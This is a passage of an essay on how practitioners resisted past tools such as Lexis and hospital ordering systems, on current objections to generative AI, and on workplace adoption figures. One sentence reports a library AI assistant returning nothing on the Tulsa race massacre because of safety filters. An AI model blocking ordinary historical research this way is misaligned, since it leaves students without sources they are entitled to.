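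Losing a skill matters less if nobody needs it any more. Few clients would mind if their accountant could no longer add up a long column by hand, but they would mind if the accountant did not notice that the total was ten times too large. Karen McBride's concern about junior staff who no longer do routine work is partly that they may not gain the experience needed to notice such errors.

In arithmetic, the nearest equivalent is estimation, the ability to judge roughly what an answer should be before working it out. Kristen Howard's modest version of the argument from precedent depends on this skill, since she wants students to work by hand until they can recognise a wrong answer. Hembree's results on estimation were positive but not statistically significant. Ellington also set out to examine estimation, but none of her 53 studies reported data on it.

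## Whether resistance followed by adoption is a real pattern

Calculators, search engines and spreadsheets are poor evidence of what usually happens when practitioners resist something, because people who cite them already know that all three succeeded. Law and medicine offer less familiar cases, including two failures.

### Lawyers and Lexis

Lawyers began the work that led to Lexis, the best-known legal database. According to *The Computer in the Law Firm*, a conference paper on its origins, a group of them in Ohio started looking into computers in 1964, hoping to spend less time taking books off library shelves. They had a working system by 1968. Lexis went on sale in April 1973 with court decisions from only two states, Ohio and New York.

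Many lawyers refused to use the legal database Lexis because they considered computer work a secretary's job, according to Above the Law, a legal news site. H. Donald Wilson, who led the development of Lexis, gave law students free or cheap access in the hope that they would pay for it once they were practicing. He also persuaded the Supreme Court to let its clerks compete against Lexis, which found more relevant cases than they did.

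Other lawyers took up computerized legal research quickly, though nobody seems to have counted those who refused. Lexis's annual sales rose from $3.9 million in 1975 to $31.9 million in 1980, according to LawNext's *Chronology of Legal Technology* (2010). *Computerized Research in the Law* (Stewart, 1976), a report for the state attorneys general, noted that a number of prestigious private firms already used such a system.

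An objection about status is hard to prove right or wrong. Stewart's more practical objection was that a computer finds only the words a judge used, whereas a human indexer can file a case under an idea the judge never named. *Computer-Assisted Legal Research*, an early analysis of Lexis, made the same point, describing lawyers as free of the indexer but "enslaved to a different master".

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how many relevant documents two lawyers could find among nearly 40,000 while defending a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers said they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents on each question, and they kept asking for new searches until they believed they had them. On average, the searches found only 20 percent. Because 79 percent of the documents retrieved were relevant,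 the lawyers had no sign of how much they were missing. In a reply to the study, the computer scientist Salton (1986) called this performance typical of existing systems.

The experiment used an IBM program to search the evidence in one case, not Lexis to search published decisions, and a lawyer who needs only one good precedent can tolerate low recall. Still, the critics had identified a real weakness, and lawyers adopted word searching anyway.

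### Doctors and two kinds of program

In the 1970s researchers built expert systems to help doctors diagnose illness and choose treatments. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on antibiotics, never came into clinical use, and its builders extensively revised its successor to overcome the barriers that had kept MYCIN out of hospitals. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed the field's disappointing results partly on over-ambitious design. In the "Greek Oracle" model, a doctor gave the program the facts of a case and waited for its answer. Doctors mostly didn't use these programs, but there is little sign that they campaigned against them.

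Doctors at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles openly resisted a system, introduced in autumn 2002, that required them to type orders for drugs and tests into a computer instead of writing them on paper. *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper*, a 2005 Washington Post story carried by NBC News, reports that the hospital built the $34 million system itself, consulted only a fraction of its 2,000 doctors, and introduced it everywhere at once. A lung specialist said that a task that once took three minutes by hand now took 30 to 40 minutes. Another doctor timed colleagues with a stopwatch to prove that the delays were exaggerated.

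Doctors complained most loudly about automatic warnings. One specialist rounded a patient's recommended antibiotic dose up from 928 milligrams to 1 gram because pharmacies dispense the drug in multiples of 250 milligrams, and the computer rejected the order. Doctors also said that the system endangered patients, according to Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003). In *Surviving an EHR launch*, Wachter (2015) describes a baby who received the anaesthetic for his circumcision a day early. In January 2003 several hundred doctors demanded that the hospital end the experiment, and it gave in. The system had lasted three months according to the Post, and less than one according to Wachter.

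The system also caught errors. One veteran doctor had been prescribing a drug at ten times the proper dose for twenty years while nurses quietly corrected his orders, and he found out only when the computer flagged one. Doctors withdrew 35 percent of the orders that triggered a warning, which the surgeon in charge of the hospital's information services took as a sign that the warnings prevented harm. The figure may overstate the benefit, because it could include harmless orders like the rounded-up antibiotic.

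Only about 6 percent of American hospitals had computerised ordering in 2005. Between 2010 and 2014 the federal government paid about $30 billion in incentives for electronic health records, and tens of thousands of hospitals and doctors' offices installed them. In *Lessons learned from implementation of computerized provider order entry*, staff at five hospitals described fears of extra work, but none of those interviewed wanted to go back to paper. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department*, a review of research, reports that such systems reduced medication errors. It also reports that doctors overlooked warnings because there were so many, and that one hospital's death rate rose after it introduced a system.

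### The cases side by side

The table scores each tool on the first three claims in the argument from precedent.

| Tool | Did practitioners resist? | How did they come to adopt it? | Were the fears wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Some librarians did; others dismissed it | By choice | Partly. Libraries survived, but their reference desks lost much of their work |
| Wikipedia | Some librarians and historians | By choice, with rules against citing it | Largely on accuracy, but the objection to citing it stands |
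| Calculator | Some teachers, mainly over young children | By choice and by school policy, with limits in tests | Yes for average pupils over a few months; otherwise uncertain |
| Spreadsheet | No sign of it among accountants | By choice | Yes for accountants' jobs, no for clerks' jobs or hidden errors |
| Legal databases | Some lawyers | By choice, helped by free access for students | No, as regards word searching |
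| Medical expert systems | Little sign of it | They did not | Unknown, since so few doctors used them |
| Cedars-Sinai's first ordering system | Several hundred doctors | By order of the hospital, which soon gave it up | No, at least in part |
| Later hospital ordering systems | Many feared extra work; open resistance is less clear | By decision of hospitals, with federal money | Partly. Medication errors fell, but new kinds appeared |

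No tool fits all three claims without qualification. The calculator comes closest, which may be why people cite it so often.

Resistance is also a poor predictor of adoption. The spreadsheet and the medical expert system met the least resistance, but the spreadsheet spread quickly while hardly anyone used the expert system. Adoption also means different things in different cases. An accountant who bought VisiCalc with his own money had judged it useful, whereas a doctor whose hospital installed an ordering system may have had no say.

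### The failures that drop out of view

These eight cases can't show how often resisted tools are eventually adopted, because they aren't a random sample of the tools practitioners have resisted. Everill makes this objection to the calculator story. She calls the error survivorship bias, which means judging from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that failed.

Forgetting failed tools can greatly exaggerate how often resisted tools are adopted. Suppose practitioners have resisted 20 tools, of which 10 came into general use and 10 disappeared. If historians and journalists remember 9 of the successes but only 2 of the failures, anyone who relies on them will conclude that 82 percent of resisted tools (9 of 11) were adopted, when the true rate is 50 percent.

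Even the true rate would not show whether resistance makes any difference unless it is compared with the rate for tools that nobody resisted. If 80 percent of unresisted tools catch on, resistance may slow adoption, or people may mostly resist bad tools. If only 30 percent do, resisted tools succeed more often. That could easily happen, since people seldom fight a tool they expect to fail, as with librarians and early web search.

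*Generative AI as Support, Not Replacement, in Human-Centered Design* (Talakoob, 2026) compares generative AI with computer-generated film imagery, which the Oscars once treated as cheating, and telephone poles, which New York property owners were sawing down in 1889. Both technologies survived the backlash against them. Talakoob says the backlash against AI may still reflect real concerns. But the two examples cannot show how often such a backlash fails, since they were chosen because it failed. The telephone pole example also does not show resistance by practitioners, since the people cutting down the poles were homeowners and shopkeepers.

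### Four explanations

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a cycle with four stages. People start to worry about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians take up the worry and leave it to scientists to find an answer. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead. In 1941 an American paediatrician concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Few parents fear radio dramas today, but Orben argues that this is because people moved on to television, not because research settled the question.

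Orben's theory predicts that concern about a technology fades when the next one appears. The theory is about children's leisure, so it is weak evidence about accountants or doctors. It fits even calculators badly, because teachers went on arguing about them long after schools had bought computers, and England restricted them again in 2014. But if Orben is right about other technologies, people may have stopped worrying about a tool without anyone having shown that it was harmless, so the third claim in the argument from precedent needs better support than it usually gets.

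Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation who taught at Harvard, argued in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) that people oppose new technologies because they expect to lose income, power or part of their way of life, and seldom just because the technology is new. This predicts that people who stand to lose will resist even when society as a whole gains, and that those who profit will resist little. Accountants, who profited from the spreadsheet, welcomed it. At Cedars-Sinai, doctors who also had a private practice to run had the least time to spare, while salaried doctors were more receptive and nurses, who no longer had to decipher handwriting, were thrilled. The theory is harder to test once "loss" includes pride and habit, because an observer can nearly always find some loss of that kind afterwards.

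In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as competing for control over tasks. He argued that a profession defends the work that defines it and hands routine work to subordinates. This predicts that accountants will give up adding but guard their judgement, and that librarians will object when a machine starts answering questions, much as Nelson and Irwin found. It also suggests that professionals will object when a machine means they have to do routine work again. Lawyers in the 1970s, for example, thought typing was for secretaries, and doctors at Cedars-Sinai were happy to read test results on a screen but objected to entering orders themselves.

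Abbott's theory predicts that people will resist a machine that can do their central task even if their pay is safe, while Juma's predicts this only if losing standing counts as a loss. Librarians are the closest case, but their pay and posts were not clearly safe, so their case can't show which theory is right.

Path dependence means that early choices, some of them accidental, determine later ones. Everill cites the economist Dominique Foray, who argued in 1997 that a sequence of such choices can give one technology "the attributes of the fittest". The theory predicts that a widely used tool may not be the best one available and that objections have the most effect early, but it does not predict who will resist.

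Legal databases are a good example. Most American courts required lawyers to cite cases by the page numbers in West Publishing's printed volumes. When Lexis announced in 1985 that it would show those numbers for every page, West, which had a newer database of its own, sued. An appeals court sided with West at a preliminary stage, and Lexis later licensed the numbers. The citation convention gave West leverage over the older service regardless of which database was better.

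### How much a run of false alarms counts

Survivorship bias weakens the argument from precedent but does not invalidate it. If people have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that a new tool would ruin some mental ability, that is a reason to doubt the next such prediction.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept this reasoning but also explain its limits. They examine an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues, in which people with accurate AI agents make less effort themselves and so add less to shared knowledge. In the model, shared knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply, and nobody has measured whether they do. Kallel and El Louadi recall that Socrates feared writing would make people forgetful, and that printing, the telephone and the internet caused similar alarm. They conclude that this record "should lower the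 prior assigned to any new instance", where the prior is the probability assigned before looking at the evidence on that instance.

A rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a rough idea of how much past false alarms should lower the estimated chance that the next alarm is true. The rule adds one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false one to the record. After ten false alarms and no true ones, the chance that the next is true is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8 percent. Suppose three other alarms were right but people forgot them because the tools disappeared. The full record is then three true alarms out of thirteen, and the chance is (3 + 1)/(13 + 2), or about 27 percent. Forgetting those three cases makes the estimate less than a third of what it should be.

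Direct evidence should then change the starting probability of 8 percent, which is odds of about 1 to 11. If an experimental result is three times as likely when the alarm is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 11, a probability of about 21 percent. A few such results would outweigh the whole history, and a few in the other direction would make the alarm hardly worth discussing.

All this assumes that the earlier alarms and the current one about AI are of the same kind. Kallel and El Louadi doubt this, saying that earlier tools mostly stored, transmitted or extended people's thinking, whereas AI agents are the first to offer a substitute for drawing conclusions. They are not the first, because MYCIN was offering doctors conclusions about antibiotics half a century ago. But doctors did not adopt MYCIN, so there is no record from it of what happens to practitioners who rely on such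 a program for years. The closest precedent for generative AI in this respect is therefore a tool that failed, and the usual list leaves out such failures.

Their list also makes the fears easy to refute. They write that the calculator "did not destroy mathematicians", but few teachers had predicted that it would. Teachers worried about children's arithmetic, where the evidence is mixed. Counting each old fear as simply false makes the record look more consistent than it is.

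### When resistance changes the tool

Cedars-Sinai tried again with a new ordering system, which went live in March 2012. Darren Dworkin, the hospital's chief information officer, told HIStalk (2012), a health technology site, that more than 90 percent of orders went through it from the first weekend. This time the hospital bought the software instead of writing it. Doctors and nurses helped choose it, joined the design teams and tested it, sometimes with over 200 people in a hotel ballroom. The hospital installed the whole system in seven phases, leaving time for changes between them. It also limited "decision support", which includes automatic warnings, to keep the system easy to use.

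Dworkin was praising his own project, and he had not worked at Cedars-Sinai during the first attempt. But he agreed with the doctors of 2003 on the main point, that the original "was not great software". The doctors rejected one program for computerised ordering and later accepted a different one, which the hospital had chosen and introduced with their earlier complaints in mind. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end could miss the change of program and conclude that the doctors had resisted computerised ordering itself and then accepted it.

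*Care Provider Order Entry (CPOE)* (2007) describes one such system, which most of the doctors at El Camino Hospital used from the early 1970s. A general dislike of computers is therefore an unlikely explanation for the revolt.

Because of the revolt, Cedars-Sinai went nine years without the system's checks on drug orders. In 2005 the doctor who oversaw the hospital's safety procedures said that extra staff were double- and triple-checking by hand what technology could do better. Nobody has worked out whether the delay harmed more patients than the faulty system would have.

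Calculators raise the same difficulty for the third claim. Most of the reassuring experiments took place in classes that still taught written arithmetic, which critics wanted and had helped to preserve. The results might have been worse if schools had dropped it altogether, so they don't show that the critics had nothing to worry about.

Resistance does not always have this effect. Librarians who warned that Google would gain too much control over access to books did little to change how the company grew. Lawyers who thought keyboards were beneath them did nothing to improve Lexis, though they may have prompted Wilson's offer to students.

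Timing probably explains part of the difference. Orben quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, "it is no longer easily controlled". Early critics have to object before they can prove any harm, and some of them will be wrong. The Cedars-Sinai doctors objected within months, when the hospital could still go back to paper.

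## What opponents of generative AI object to

Generative AI is still new enough that people who object to it can hope to influence how employers and schools use it. Librarians, university teachers, novelists, translators and journalists have published their reasons for objecting. Some refuse to use the software, while others would accept it on terms their managers have so far rejected.

### Librarians

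In 2013 a German librarian, Anne Christensen, suggested eight reasons why her colleagues disliked discovery layers, which search a library's catalogue and its electronic journals together. In May 2025 Birkhoff, a librarian in Düsseldorf, examined which of these reasons applied to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations.

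Most of the objections to library discovery layers that Christensen listed also applied to AI search. Librarians had not asked for either system, and both made a lot of work. Relevance ranking had already made it harder to explain to readers why one result came above another, and it is even harder to see how an AI assistant picks its documents. Christensen's list included the charge that discovery layers make users "dumb and lazy". Birkhoff thinks AI search carries a similar risk, because a reader who gets a finished answer must either trust it or spend time checking it. She doubts that librarians will lose their jobs to AI search right away, but expects fewer openings.

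Birkhoff wants librarians to learn how these systems work and help build their own, so she is not really an opponent. One reader complained that she made librarians look "narrow, regressive and self-interested". Another reader reported that the AI assistant in a library search system found nothing on the Tulsa race massacre of 1921, although the ordinary search found sources. The vendor blamed its AI supplier's safety filters. Returning no results seems worse than ranking them badly, since a student may conclude that nobody has written on the subject.

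In *AI in Academic Libraries, Part Two*, a conversation published the same month, Monnier, Noe and Gibson are more hostile. Noe and Monnier refuse to use generative AI. Noe, who works at Harvard's medical library, had never knowingly used ChatGPT. He objects mainly to the technology's harm to the environment and to workers, though he can imagine it being valuable in drug development. Monnier adds "-ai" to her web searches to keep AI answers out. Gibson, whose position is closer to doubt, has used Microsoft's Copilot at work but has too many questions about privacy to use it much.

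Noe also cites census data suggesting that the United States has lost nearly 80,000 librarian positions since 2006. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show nowhere near as large a drop, so the two sources must count librarians differently. Most of the loss he describes would also predate ChatGPT. He argues that librarians spent those years chasing one new technology after another and that this did not save their jobs.

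In *Investigating the “Feeling Rules” of Generative AI and Imagining Alternative Futures*, Baer (2025) objects to the pressure on librarians to sound enthusiastic about generative AI. "Feeling rules" is the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for norms about which emotions people should have and show. Baer's main example is a draft list of AI skills from the Association of College and Research Libraries, which included a willingness to experiment with AI tools. By that standard, a librarian who had studied the tools carefully and decided against them might count as incompetent. Many librarians criticised the draft, and the committee's leaders said they would revise it. Baer describes her own views as usually out of step with what her profession says about AI, so published refusals like hers may not be typical.

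### Teachers, writers and translators

In July 2025 university and school teachers published *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI*, which gathered 1,467 signatures. The signatories promise not to use generative AI to mark students' work or design courses, and not to rewrite their courses to include it. Their reasons include the piracy of artists' work, carbon emissions and harm to students' learning. Furze (2025), in *The Right to Resist*, defends the letter against the criticism that it calls for a ban. Most of the letter's commitments concern what the signatories themselves will do, although they also ask institutions to respect their choice.

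American college writing teachers made a similar demand through their professional association, the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC). Its members resolved on 6 March 2026 that students and teachers may refuse to "sign up for, prompt, or otherwise use" generative AI in writing classes. CCCC's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) bases this right on academic freedom and cites worries about learning loss and increasingly uniform prose. It also opposes policing students who do use AI. Teachers who use AI should ideally offer alternative assignments, so a teacher who has built a course around the software would have to prepare parts of it twice. The resolution refers to "top-down institutional mandates" at some colleges but names none, so it is weak evidence that colleges are forcing anyone to use AI.

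Some academics are more concerned about money and influence. *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), an open letter to Dutch universities, asks them to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies. Opponents also worry about mentorship. Sandy's *Human Writing Across the Curriculum* (2025), presented at a workshop for university teachers, lists "breaks chain of mentorship" among the reasons to refuse AI. Karen McBride had a similar worry about junior accountants.

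Novelists have a more direct grievance, since AI companies trained their models on novels. In *Against AI*, an open letter published by Lit Hub in June 2025, more than 70 writers told American publishers that the companies had taken their work without consent or payment. Michigan Public (2025) reported that over 1,100 people signed the accompanying petition within a day. The signatories of the letter concede that AI is "here to stay" and could bring real benefits, but they want publishers to promise never to release books created by machines and to hire only human narrators for audiobooks.

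They also ask publishers to promise not to replace employees with AI, and not to rewrite employees' job descriptions so that, for example, a copy-editor spends the day correcting a machine's copy-editing. That copy-editor would still earn a salary but would no longer do the copy-editing. Andrew Abbott's theory that professions defend their central tasks predicts this second demand better than a theory based only on income.

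Translators protested in November 2025, when Amazon announced Kindle Translate, which promised authors "publication-ready translations in a few days, for free". CEATL and EWC's *Books cannot be translated in a click!* (2025), a joint letter from European federations of literary translators and writers, argues that AI misses humour and metaphor, flattens a text and threatens translators' livelihoods. Bad translations can still put good translators out of work, because a publisher may settle for a worse translation that costs nothing, and readers who don't know the original language can't easily tell what they have lost.

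### Journalists' contracts

Journalists have turned more of their objections into enforceable rules than the other groups have. NewsGuild-CWA (2025), the main American journalists' union, counted more than 50 contracts with language on AI by December 2025. The union announced in *Standing Up to Protect Journalism from AI Slop* (2025) that its members at Politico had won an arbitration case over AI tools that the company introduced without following their contract's safeguards.

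Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes a dispute at McClatchy, a newspaper company that uses a tool built on Anthropic's Claude to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. At the Sacramento Bee, which has a union contract covering AI, reporters keep their names off these versions. Ariane Lange, who interviews the families of people killed in traffic, said, "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally." At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union, the reporter's name stayed on, next to a note about AI assistance. Journalists there then formed a union with AI protections as one of its two priorities. They had a contract in under four months, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract* (2026).

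Few of these journalists want to get rid of AI altogether, and union bargaining over it usually leads to restricted adoption. According to Columbia Journalism Review, nobody pushed for a complete ban in talks between McClatchy and its Pacific Northwest unions. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories, but copy editors and photographers have no such protection. *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that staff picketed for this reason in September 2026.

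Managers reply that the technology is changing too fast for them to make promises in a contract that lasts several years. The New York Times already forbids AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review, but is reluctant to put that rule in a contract. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, takes much the same view, and its staff held a one-day strike in April 2026 partly over AI. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor, sees the same uncertainty as a reason for unions to bargain now, before contracts that give journalists no say become standard. The managers' argument is reasonable against naming particular tools in a contract, but less convincing against a general rule that a person must check the result, since managers already have such a rule.

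### Which objections are new

Opponents of generative AI raise all eight objections in this table, and web search drew a version of nearly every one.

| Objection | Search engines | Calculators | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, over sources and ranking | Little sign of it | Yes, over hidden formulas |
| Loss of skill | Yes | Yes, the main objection | Little sign at the time |
| Loss of role | Yes, among librarians | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
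| Jobs | Yes, among librarians | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| Use of people's work without consent | Yes, in lawsuits | No | No |
| Energy use | Yes, but mainly in the press | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| Concentration of power | Yes, over Google's book scanning | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| Being made to use the tool | Yes, over library search systems modelled on web search | Little sign of it | Little sign of it; managers often bought their own |

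There may have been more objections than the record shows, since some people, such as accounting clerks, left hardly any record. The objection about accuracy has changed since web search. Librarians complained that Google led students to bad pages, whereas a language model can produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact that may not appear on any page.

People objected to technology companies using their work without consent before generative AI. The Authors Guild and several publishers sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books without permission. The publishers settled, but the Guild continued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the scanning was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. An important reason was that Google's search showed only short extracts, which could not replace the book. Belgian newspapers also sued Google over headlines and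 extracts in its news service, and won.

Google copied books so that people could find them, whereas generative AI companies copy them to build systems that can write other books, which people might buy instead. Fortune (2024) quotes an artists' petition that calls unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of the people who made the works.

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about how much this competition matters. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use. He compared the authors' complaint to a complaint about schools teaching children to write. He did not excuse the company's collection of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in a case against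 Meta, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. The Google Books case is a precedent for copying without consent, but it leaves the question of competition mostly open.

The objection to energy use is closer to being new. In 2009 the Sunday Times compared two Google searches to boiling a kettle, and Google replied that a search caused about 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide, but the librarians who warned students off Google had other reasons. Now the objection appears in both the writers' letter and the teachers' letter, and Noe lists it among his main reasons for refusing. Neither letter gives figures for energy use. One librarian's refusal saves very little energy, so it makes more sense as a protest than as a way to reduce energy use.

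Employers generally did not have to force staff to use search engines, calculators or spreadsheets. Some now require staff to use AI for a set time or to use up a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). In a November 2026 open letter, Microsoft workers wrote that "enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse" (Kerr, *Joyless and demoralizing*, 2026). Technology workers at the New York Times object to their managers' use of AI, and their union filed grievances accusing the company of using it to monitor their performance (Flood, *New York Times accused of deploying AI surveillance on tech staff*, 2026).

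Software companies can also impose AI by adding it to products people already use. Monnier complained about a Zoom notice on AI transcription whose only button was "Ok". When Google added a language model to Google Scholar, the blog post *Google Scholar finally falls to “AI in everything”* (2025) complained that every app now adds one "whether users want it or not".

Requiring workers to use a tool is new compared with calculators, search engines and spreadsheets, but employers have required other software before. Cedars-Sinai required its doctors to use its first ordering system, and the doctors got rid of it.

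Opponents also fear less visible job losses. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) describes a report by the union for nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale. The union says the university is shrinking its workforce through "passive automation" rather than mass layoffs. If posts disappear only when people leave, there are no dismissals to protest. Accounting clerks' jobs could have disappeared in much the same way in the 1980s.

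### How many practitioners agree

CEATL and EWC together represent about 260,000 authors and translators, but their letter doesn't say whether anyone consulted those members. The writing teachers' resolution passed at an annual business meeting, which usually attracts the most committed members.

Surveys of translators give a better idea, although they are already old. In October 2023, about 1,500 literary translators answered a questionnaire from their European federation. CEATL (2024) reports that half had chosen to use AI for a literary translation, mostly a few times and for single phrases or sentences. About 70 percent found it hardly useful or not useful at all, which expresses doubt rather than resistance. Only about 10 percent had ever been asked to correct a machine translation.

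In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* adds that only 78 translators replied, out of more than 900 members, so 36 percent is about 28 people. Even if those 78 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 25 to 47 percent. The sample was probably not random, since translators who had lost work had more reason to reply. Translators also can't always tell why a publisher stopped hiring them. Still, the survey suggests that generative AI had already reduced some translators' work or income.

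The earliest evidence on office workers more generally comes from workshops that Google researchers held with 54 people in seven industries in July 2023. Most participants expected AI to do menial work under human review, according to *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues, 2024). They worried that it would worsen existing trends, including deskilling and disinformation, but did not generally foresee drastic change. Their expectations may well have changed since AI agents arrived.

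### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade, two thirds of the district's total. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) lists exceptions, such as for pupils with disabilities who need the software. Up to 50,000 high school students may use selected AI tools in supervised pilot classes, in one case for no more than 15 minutes a week. Los Angeles barred all students from using AI on district devices for the school year, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (2026).

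These bans are better evidence of opposition among the public than among practitioners. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) traces both to parents' concern about technology in schools, and New York's teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. Some parents wanted tighter restrictions. Kelly Clancy, who leads a campaign group, objected that the high school pilots would make students "guinea pigs for big tech". Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, made the opposite complaint, that children from richer families will learn to use AI anyway and poor children will not.

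Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York had blocked it the following month, according to Tech Policy Press. New York then reversed its decision and set up an AI policy office. Los Angeles later allowed approved tools for students aged 13 and over who had completed some instruction, K-12 Dive reports. In 2025 a supporter of the argument from precedent could have cited both districts as examples of resistance followed by adoption, but a year later both were restricting AI again. England also reversed its policy on calculators, though over decades.

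The new bans will be harder to enforce than a calculator rule, partly because Google now puts an AI summary above its search results by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summaries, although they can hardly avoid seeing them. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that turning off generative AI for whole schools may be impossible. He thinks districts that say they are banning it probably mean chatbots and tools that write a student's essay or solve a maths problem. Individual districts in five more states also have bans, according to Conduit Street's *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* (2026).

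### What supporters reply

Some supporters accept much of the criticism but think refusal is futile. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* calls opponents' anxieties legitimate but argues that resistance is "neither realistic nor sustainable" because so many students and workers use AI and companies are investing so much in it. This argument gives writing teachers a practical reason to teach the software, since their students will probably encounter it at work, but it does not address the objections about consent or learning.

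In *What Do We Actually Mean by “AI-Powered Search”?*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) says that people use the phrase for at least four different things, and that an objection to one may not apply to another. He mentions someone who had avoided Google Scholar's new AI search because of the AI label but became interested after reading how it worked.

Shelley, who is sceptical of AI search, similarly distinguishes three kinds of feature. The first turns a question into a Boolean query and runs an ordinary search. The second uses semantic search, which matches texts by meaning, so a search for "heart attack" can find an article that only says "myocardial infarction". The third writes an answer, which Shelley thinks introduces too many new ways to fail. Only this third kind can produce hallucinated facts, so a librarian who objects to hallucination need not reject semantic search. Someone who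 objects to how companies obtained their training data might reject all three.

Discussion on Tay's blog also compares the reaction to AI with librarians' past hostility to Google Scholar, and suggests two motives for that hostility: librarians needed to show that people used the databases their libraries paid for, and Google Scholar had no support desk for librarians who got stuck while teaching it. One reader argued that students should learn free tools because they lose access to the paid databases when they graduate. Such motives would be a reason to be wary of librarians' judgement of a free competitor, but they do not explain why librarians also complain about AI assistants that vendors sell as part of search systems their libraries already pay for.

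## How far generative AI has spread at work

Use of generative AI at work has grown despite refusals and school bans. In spring 2026, 45 percent of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used it for their jobs, up from 33 percent in summer 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). The three economists survey about 5,000 people every quarter. They modelled their main questions on ones the Census Bureau began asking about computers in 1984, to compare the two technologies.

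### Counting from the first mass-market product

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared technologies of different ages by counting the years since each one's first mass-market product. The starting dates, which they chose partly by asking ChatGPT, were 1981 for the personal computer, when IBM released its PC; 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic; and 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT came out.

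The computer figures in this table come from the Census Bureau surveys, as reported by Kominski and Newburger (1999), in *Access Denied*.

| Technology and date | Share of workers using it at work | Years since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, 1984 | 24.6% | 3 |
| Computer, 1989 | 36.8% | 8 |
| Computer, 1993 | 45.8% | 12 |
| Computer, 1997 | 49.8% | 16 |
| Generative AI, summer 2024 | 33.3% | just under 2 |
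| Generative AI, spring 2026 | 45.2% | 3½ |

Generative AI took three and a half years to reach almost the same share of workers that computers reached in twelve. The starting dates are debatable, though. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale, instead of 1981 would add four years to every computer figure in the table. The 1984 question asked about "a computer", so the answers probably also included people who used terminals connected to the large central machines that companies had owned long before 1981.

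The first version of the comparison, from 2024, concluded only that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, as published in a journal in 2026, concludes that it spread clearly faster. The 2026 version also raises the estimated share of working-age Americans who used generative AI in late 2024, at work or elsewhere, from nearly 40 percent to 45 percent.

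The internet comparison covers use anywhere, because the old surveys did not separate work from home. About 60 percent of Americans were online seven years after 1995. Generative AI had reached 62 percent of working-age adults by May 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

Price explains part of the difference. In 1984 a personal computer cost about $3,000, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT has a free version and runs on devices people already own. The gap in adoption was widest outside work, where 34 percent of adults used generative AI in 2024 and about 5 percent had used a computer in 1984.

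So the same percentage means different things for computers and generative AI. A firm that bought an employee a computer in 1984 thought the machine was worth thousands of dollars, whereas someone who types a question into ChatGPT only thinks it justifies a minute of their time. Bick and colleagues similarly note that equal adoption rates need not mean equal benefits. Search engines would be a fairer comparison, since they were also free to anyone already online, but Bick and colleagues' curves do not include them.

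### How much of the working week

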